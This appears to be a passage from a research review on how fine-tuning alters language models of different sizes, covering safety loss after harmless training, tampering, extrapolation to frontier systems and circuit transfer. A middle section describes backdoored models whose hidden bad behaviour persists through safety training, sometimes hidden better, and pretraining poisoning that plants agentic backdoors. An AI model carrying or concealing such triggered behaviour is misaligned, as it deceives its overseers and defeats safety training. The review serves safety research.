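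### Safety after harmless fine-tuning, by size

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful comparison of how well alignment training survives fine-tuning at different model sizes, in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They used LoRA to fine-tune two sizes of instruction-tuned model from each of two families on ordinary tasks, then had a safety classifier judge the models' answers to 1,840 unsafe prompts. The table shows the percentage of answers judged harmful for the version of each model that did best on its new task.

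| Fine-tuned on | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School mathematics | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |

In the Llama pair, the harm rate rose by an average of 3.1 points in the 1B model and 1.1 in the 8B model. Most of the larger model's apparent advantage comes from the yes-or-no questions. On school mathematics, both models got worse by 1.8 points. The Qwen pair is harder to interpret because the 4B model began with a harm rate of 27% and had much less safe behavior to lose. Across all the training settings, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found an average increase in harm only in the 1B Llama, while both 8B models ended close to where they had started.

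The large numbers in the last row are mostly measurement errors. Models trained to answer with a single letter also answered safety questions with a single letter, and the classifier judged many of these meaningless answers unsafe. The classifier agreed more closely with a second one that detects refusals for larger models, possibly because small models give less coherent answers. A trend in measured safety with model size can therefore come partly from the classifier. The results also depended on the test questions. After mathematics training, the 8B Llama was safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

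Other studies report much larger losses from harmless training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also fine-tuned an 8B Llama 3.1 model on school mathematics with LoRA and found substantial damage to its safety, though less than from training on harmful data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a rise of under two points for the same model and kind of data. Differences in setup can evidently outweigh the differences they found between model sizes. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that even minor changes to training or testing, such as how randomly the model samples its answers, can noticeably change the measured safety.

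The amount of alignment data also affects how well alignment survives fine-tuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, two Llama 3 models with different amounts of alignment data complied with no harmful requests at first. After fine-tuning on only 100 ordinary instructions, the model with less alignment data complied with 85.7% of harmful requests and the one with more complied with 59.6%. More alignment data helped alignment survive in this test, but it led to a faster decline in Ji and colleagues' reversion test. Skills the models had learned by fine-tuning declined much less than refusals, so a size comparison that measures only forgotten skills would miss most of the safety loss.

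The length of the later training could also distort a comparison. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a theory of how unrelated training damages safety. At first, the updates point away from the directions that matter for safety, so the damage is close to zero. The curvature of the new task's loss then bends the path towards those directions. The drift into them grows with the square of training time and the damage with the square of the drift, so early damage grows with the fourth power of time. By this rule, doubling the training time would cause 16 times the damage, so unequal step counts could easily create an apparent effect of model size. The rule covers only early training, and it can't be a complete account, because safety in the tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues generally got worse in the first one or two passes over the data and then recovered.

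### Opposing data, by size

Hossain and colleagues tested resistance to tampering over the widest range of model sizes. They evaluated 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, and for each one searched for the tampering that made it most harmful without lowering its score on a knowledge test by more than a tenth. Small models scored lower for harm after tampering. The 0.6B Qwen3 base model, for example, averaged 0.76 on the harm scale, compared with 0.84 for the 8B version. The smaller model's lower score reflects weaker ability rather than greater resistance, because the two refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time) and the smaller model's harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

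They also tried two larger models with a shorter search. In one test, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 against 0.81 for the 8B version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 against 0.83 for its 8B version. In a second test, the two Qwen sizes scored about the same, at 0.88 and 0.89. Greater scale gave no protection, but the results don't show that larger models revert more easily, because the search measured how harmful a model can become, while reversion is about how much data it takes to get there.

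The data poisoning study by Bowen and colleagues is still the closest thing to a reversion test across many model sizes, but it can't distinguish fragile safety training from faster learning in general.

### Do unwanted behaviors follow the same rule?

If larger models retained all trained behavior better, alignment training would be harder to undo, but so would any training that had instilled something harmful. Concern about harmful behavior persisting became prominent in 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave badly only under particular conditions. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the bad behavior could persist through several standard kinds of safety training. Training on deliberately provocative prompts sometimes taught the models to hide it better.

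More recently, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that an unwanted behavior planted in pretraining survived ordinary later training more often in larger models, across sizes of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. All three models were pretrained on the same number of tokens, so the cause could be the larger models' parameter count or their having fewer tokens per parameter. The larger models may also have learned the behavior better initially. The earlier paper *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* didn't test whether planted behavior survives realistic safety training, but it found hints that continued clean training may remove it.

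Good behavior learned in pretraining can also persist through later training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models and added documents in which AI systems behave well to one model's data, making up about 1% of the total. In test scenarios, that model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on ordinary data. After identical later training, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the figures were 9% and 34%.

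The extra documents about badly behaved AI had a weaker effect. They raised the misaligned share from 45% to 51% before later training, but after that training the model was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target. They also found that some other ways of adding such documents caused lasting harm.

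*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) found a more persistent effect of bad data. For one model, the share of misaligned data fell from 80% to 5% over pretraining. A second model saw the same total amount, but the share rose over time. The first model behaved better at the end of pretraining, but fine-tuning then improved it less, and it ended up about as misaligned as a model that had seen a high share throughout.

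Misalignment that comes from fine-tuning is much easier to reverse. Huang and colleagues removed most of it with a few training steps on harmless data, and opposing data also quickly removed good behavior. How easily a behavior can be removed seems to depend at least as much on when the model learned it as on whether anyone wanted it.

How well a behavior survives probably also depends on how often later training affects it. Ordinary training contains almost no data that opposes a behavior that appears only under rare conditions, while refusing competes with following instructions, which most later training rewards. Hidden bad behavior could therefore survive better than refusals in the same model, even if the model had learned both equally well. None of these studies tested this directly.

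A study could test it across sizes without weakening any real safeguard by using harmless stand-ins. One could be a common habit, such as ending every answer with a question, and the other a habit that appears only when the user mentions a rare subject. For each size in one family, the researchers would:

1. Train both habits to the same level, using equally varied data, and record how many examples this took.
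2. Fine-tune a copy on unrelated data for equal steps, at several learning rates, and calculate the survival of each habit.
3. Train another copy on opposing data and record the reversion count for each habit.
4. Teach a third copy a new harmless habit and count the examples it needs, as a measure of general learning speed.
5. Divide the reversion count by the count from step 4.

If this ratio stays constant as models grow, larger models revert faster only because they learn everything faster. If it falls, their earlier training is easier to undo. The survival scores show separately whether a larger model is less likely to lose its alignment by accident when a developer adapts it for ordinary work.

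## Extending results from small open models to frontier systems

Most of what researchers know about how fine-tuning changes a model internally comes from models with 0.1 to 32 billion parameters, usually after one short run of supervised fine-tuning. Frontier systems can be ten to a hundred times larger, often have a different design and go through weeks of further training. Even a real trend in small models gives only a loose prediction at that size. Circuits found in one model often don't match those in another model of the same size. Measurements of frontier systems will have to come mostly from their developers, who could make them without releasing any weights.

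### What separates the tested models from frontier systems

The companies behind the strongest closed models publish little about how they build them, so even the figure for GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that closed models also come without a base model to compare them with. Open-weight developers disclose more. Reflection describes its largest model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and DeepSeek describes its own in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which estimates that the model is about three to six months behind the leading closed ones.

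| | Models in most size studies | Beam | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 0.1–32 billion | 501 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | Usually all | 23 billion | 49 billion |
| Pretraining tokens per parameter | About 40–4,000 | 47 | 21 |
| Pretraining tokens per parameter used | About the same | About 1,020 | About 670 |

The two large models have a mixture-of-experts design. Most of their layers contain many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router network picks a few of them for each token. Beam has 256 experts in such a layer and uses 8 per token. This makes "larger" even more ambiguous. Beam is 16 times the size of a 32-billion-parameter model by total parameters, but smaller by parameters used per token. Its number of pretraining tokens per parameter, which may affect how much damage fine-tuning does, varies by a factor of about 20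 depending on whether one counts all parameters or only those used per token.

Mixture-of-experts models can also change in ways that weight drift misses. Reflection froze Beam's router during reinforcement learning, but the router could still send a token to different experts because the activations reaching it had changed. Training also changes most of the experts themselves. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, *SparseRL-Sync* found that 98% of the expert weight matrices changed in every one of ten consecutive updates.

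Reinforcement learning is probably the biggest gap between the tests and current practice. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) calls it the most compute-intensive stage of modern post-training. Miahi and Belilovsky ran it for 400 steps in their size comparison, while Beam's run took four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs and produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Beam's supervised fine-tuning was short and mainly taught the model response formats and some reasoning habits. Most size comparisons cover supervised fine-tuning, which was a small part of Beam's training.

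Supervised fine-tuning of large models may be more similar to the small-model tests than the difference in data volume suggests. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia describes a first supervised stage with 204,800 packed sequences of 294,912 tokens each, or about 60 billion tokens in total. At 64 sequences per update, that is only 3,200 updates, with a peak learning rate of 0.000015. Li and colleagues gave their 7B model between 1,875 and 4,500 updates at 0.00002. Under Adam, how far a weight moves depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of updates, so individual weights may have moved about as far in both models.

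Frontier models also go through several rounds of training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists three reinforcement learning stages in a row. DeepSeek instead trains more than ten specialist models, each with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and merges them through on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own answers, and training pulls its probabilities towards those of the specialists:

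loss = Σᵢ wᵢ × KL(final model ‖ specialist i)

Reflection used much the same method to merge a specialist in long tasks with one trained for alignment. The objective compares only outputs, so the final model could copy a specialist's refusals without copying the mechanism behind them. A circuit found in the specialist might not exist in the model that people use.

Open models with a checkpoint for each training stage can show when a model changes. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well OLMo-2-7B recalls information from its prompt. Most of the improvement came during supervised fine-tuning, when failures fell from 194 to 58 per 400. They fell only to 48 by the end of the remaining stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses three lines of post-training that start from the same OLMo 3 7B base model, so the training recipe varies while size stays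 fixed. The same comparison is missing for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### How far a fitted line can reach

Suppose a tester gives four sizes of one model family the same fine-tuning and measures relative weight changes of 8.0% at 0.5 billion parameters, 6.0% at 2 billion, 5.5% at 8 billion and 4.0% at 32 billion. These numbers are invented but similar to the published ones. A straight line through their logarithms gives

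drift ≈ 7.1% × (billions of parameters)^−0.156

so each tenfold increase in size cuts drift by about 30%. The fit looks good, since no point is more than 8% from the line. The 95% range for a new model of log-size x is the line's value, in logarithms, plus or minus

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Sₓₓ)

Here n is 4, the number of sizes, and x̄ is their average log-size. The typical distance of the points from the line, s, is 0.030, and Sₓₓ, which measures how spread out the sizes are, is 1.81. The multiplier t is 4.30, which is large because four points give little information about the noise. The last term under the square root grows as the size we are predicting for gets further from the tested sizes.

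| Size | Drift on the line | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 4.1% | 2.8–6.1% |
| 320 billion | 2.9% | 1.7–4.9% |
| 3.2 trillion | 2.0% | 1.0–4.1% |

At 3.2 trillion parameters, the predicted range for drift still includes the 4.0% measured at 32 billion. The downward trend is statistically significant within the tested sizes, but the tester can't tell whether it continues beyond them.

Slightly noisier data would make the prediction almost useless. If the four measurements had been 8.2, 5.4, 6.4 and 3.8%, the line would be nearly the same, but the predicted range at 3.2 trillion would run from 0.2 to 18%. The furthest of these points is about 24% from the line, and Altaf's and Wang's figures for Qwen2.5-0.5B differed by more than that.

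Testing one larger model would narrow the prediction about as much as testing four more sizes within the original range. If the scatter stayed the same, adding those four sizes, for a total of eight, would narrow the predicted drift at 3.2 trillion parameters to about 1.4–2.8%. Adding only a 235-billion-parameter model, the size of a large open Qwen3 model, would narrow it to about 1.4–2.9%. However, that Qwen3 model is a mixture of experts, so the tester would have to decide which parameters to count. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the original line predicts a drift of 2.2% by total parameters and 3.9% by parameters used per token.

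All these ranges assume that the trend stays straight. It may not, since Schreiber and Goldstein's results on emergent misalignment looked more like a threshold near 200 billion parameters than a steady slope. Trends can also run in opposite directions in different model families, as they did for OPT and Pythia in Billa's controlled runs.

Extrapolation can work when a developer designs the experiment for it. Reflection built a "scaling ladder" of models that use from about 0.3 to 6 billion parameters per token, keeping the number of training tokens per parameter and the ratio of width to depth constant. It fitted the relation between compute and loss on held-out text, and the fit accurately predicted the loss of Beam's base model. But the last jump, from 6 to 23 billion parameters, was only about fourfold, and Reflection periodically trained the next-largest model to check its projections.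 It also learned little from models that use fewer than 0.5 billion parameters, which supply many of the data points in fine-tuning research. Pretraining loss is also a much smoother quantity than drift.

### Do circuits carry over from one model to another?

If larger models had the same circuits as small ones, researchers could study fine-tuning in a small model and expect similar results at scale. The evidence that circuits stay the same is mixed. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared two model families with different attention designs. Every attention head in Pythia has its own query, key and value weights, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped query attention, in which six or seven query heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance until a model lost 80% of its performance on a task.

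| Heads removed to do 80% damage | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Working out who receives something | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Copying a repeated pattern | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The differences between families are much larger than those between sizes. Part of this comes from how attention heads are counted. Removing one shared set of values in Qwen2.5 disables every query head that uses it, so six removals in the 7B model could affect up to 42 query heads. Counted by query heads, its pattern-copying circuit is no more compact than Pythia's. The gap in recalling facts is too large to be explained this way. But the families also have different training data and tokenizers, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of attention design.

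The Qwen2.5 results also change abruptly with size. Removing all attention heads in the first layer cut fact recall by 36% in the 0.5B model, 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model. If this change reflects a real difference in how the models are organized, results from the 0.5B model would give misleading predictions for a model three times its size. But the change may instead reflect general damage to how the models process input. The control experiments can't rule this out, because they only removed heads in other layers.

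*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) shows why a random-head control matters. In OLMo 1B, removing five selected first-layer heads cut accuracy at continuing a sequence by 81 points, but removing five random heads from the same layer cut it by 58.

Xu's main experiment held size roughly constant by comparing Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token. When the task was to work out who receives something, removing the heads that attend to the previous token lowered Pythia's accuracy by 82 points but raised OLMo's by 6 and OLMoE's by 26. OLMo relied most on heads that attend to the giver's name, and OLMoE on heads that attend to the receiver's.

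Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations of model and task share the same main circuit with a similar effect. This is slightly too strong, since OLMo and OLMoE both depended on previous-token heads to match people with cities, losing 32 and 38 points without them. Xu also suggests that mixture-of-experts models build their circuits on previous-token heads, which had the largest effect in OLMoE on three of four tasks. The study includes only one such model, so this remains a guess, but researchers could test it on larger open models.

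Learning a translation between models may work better than looking for identical circuits. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, score how important each component of a small model is for a task, then train a matrix that converts those scores into scores for a larger model. They train it to make the predicted circuit as faithful as possible, then compare that circuit with one found directly in the larger model. The table gives their results for multiple-choice questions. The published recovery rates include the score that an untrained, random matrix gets, so the last column subtracts it.

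| Small → large model | Published recovery | Recovery above random |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B → 3B | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B → 8B | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B → 8B | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 29% | 6% |

The method works well only for the smallest size step in Llama, and there the directly found circuit scored only 0.47, against 1.02 in the 8B model, so it was easy to match. The figures also use the best of up to three training setups. Shao and colleagues did show that the method needs real information from the small model, because shuffling its importance scores removed most of the benefit. Still, recovery is low for an eightfold jump in size, and the jump to frontier systems is larger. Training the matrix also requires access to the larger model's activations, so outsiders can't use it to predict circuits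 in a closed model.

All three studies look at models as released, without comparing them before and after fine-tuning, and they don't show whether the amount of mechanism reuse is similar across models. They suggest, however, that a tester should look for the circuits separately in each base model, and should not assume that a size trend from one attention design applies to another. Beam shares keys and values among groups of six query heads, much like Qwen2.5. But five out of six of Beam's layers attend to only the last 512 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4 compresses its keys and values, while Pythia and Qwen2.5 do neither.

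### Narrow fine-tuning is a poor model of real post-training

Many experiments on how bad behavior spreads train a model on one narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Minder and colleagues (2025), casts doubt on using such models to represent ordinary post-training. The study covers 33 narrowly trained models built from seven existing ones. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents to learn false facts, six were trained on bad advice and developed emergent misalignment, six were trained to play a word-guessing game, and one learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

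The researchers compared each fine-tuned model's activations with its parent's at the first five tokens of unrelated web texts, and interpreted the average differences in two ways. One technique converts a difference into related words. The other adds it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary questions, which makes the answers resemble the training data. They gave the results to an AI agent, which had to work out what the model had been trained on.

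| Information given to the agent | Found the broad subject | Found most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation results, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The traces were about as readable when Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned chat model with its original base model, a difference that also includes all of the chat training. Ordinary chat training alone left little or no readable trace. Narrow training on a subject such as cake baking can therefore stand out against everything the developer did to turn a base model into an assistant. The researchers found no clear trend in the agent's performance with model size, from 1 to 32 billion parameters.

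They attribute the traces to overfitting. All the training examples share a subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject whatever the input. When they replaced this part of the fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's, performance on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, and performance on ordinary text improved in two.

To make the traces fainter, the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the 40,000 fine-tuning examples. Adding one ordinary text for every ten examples weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, and training on fewer examples had a similar drawback. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model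 still learns the intended behavior.

In a size comparison, a large drift after narrow training may mostly reflect how strongly each model overfits to one subject. Testers should run at least one condition with mixed data and check that models of every size have learned the target behavior equally well. Otherwise, a model that learned the behavior less well would look like one that needed less change to learn it.

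### What a developer could measure and publish

A frontier developer has the base model, all the intermediate checkpoints and often smaller models built to the same design. It could publish the following without releasing weights:

1. The relative weight change in each layer after each stage of training, with the steps, learning rate and typical size of the original weights.
2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the base and final models' next-token probabilities on a fixed public set of texts, including instructions as well as web pages.
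3. Debiased CKA and plain activation distance at several depths on the same texts. For a mixture of experts, this should include the share of tokens that the router sends to different experts.
4. For a few standard tasks, the share of the final model's gain that the base model's circuit recovers, and the chance-corrected overlap between the two circuits.
5. How well harmless trained habits survive unrelated training, and how many opposing examples it takes to undo them.
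6. All of these at each size of the developer's own ladder, with a prediction for the largest model recorded before anyone measures it.

Reflection reports a median divergence of 0.00022 nats per token (nats are units of information based on natural logarithms) between the version of Beam that wrote each training answer and the version being trained, which was about five updates ahead. Right after a restart, when the two versions matched, the figure was 0.000087, so about 0.00013 comes from those five updates. This doesn't show how far the model moved overall. Over a hypothetical 1,000 updates, the total would be roughly 0.03 nats per token if the changes pointed in random directions and around 5 if they all pointed the same way. Comparing the base and final models directly would give the actual total.

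The same report also contains evidence on whether skills survive further training. For about a quarter of the reinforcement learning run, Reflection trained Beam only on mathematics, science and competitive programming, and its software engineering scores held steady. In a later phase, Reflection trained it only on software engineering, without harming its other skills. This is encouraging for a 501-billion-parameter model, but the evidence comes from parts of one run, and Reflection didn't report the same experiment at smaller sizes.

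Reflection published one size comparison for alignment training. With the same safety-training setup, increasing the alignment specialist from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut refusals of harmless requests by 48.7%. The larger size helped the model tell harmless requests from harmful ones. The result doesn't show how much either model changed internally or how easily the training could be undone.

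*SparseRL-Sync* makes the widest published comparison of weight changes, covering open models of 8, 30, 106 and 671 billion parameters during reinforcement learning. At every size, at least 98% of the stored weights stayed the same from one update to the next. The 671B model had the largest share of unchanged weights, over 99.5%, but the 106B model had the smallest, so the share did not rise steadily with size. The number format mattered more than model size. In the 30B model, with the same kind of training, 2.4% of weights changed in one 16-bit format, 0.6% in another and 0.07% in an 8-bit format.

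OpenAI's study of features in GPT-4o is the closest thing to an internal comparison of a closed frontier model before and after fine-tuning, but it examined only narrow fine-tuning at one size. No developer seems to have published the base-to-final measurements above for a frontier system, let alone for several sizes.

Developers may hesitate to publish weight distances partly because they reveal details of the training recipe. They could instead publish ratios, such as the largest model's weight distance divided by that of a model a tenth of its size after the same fine-tuning. A ratio would reveal much less about the recipe, and the claim that larger models change less is a claim about such ratios.
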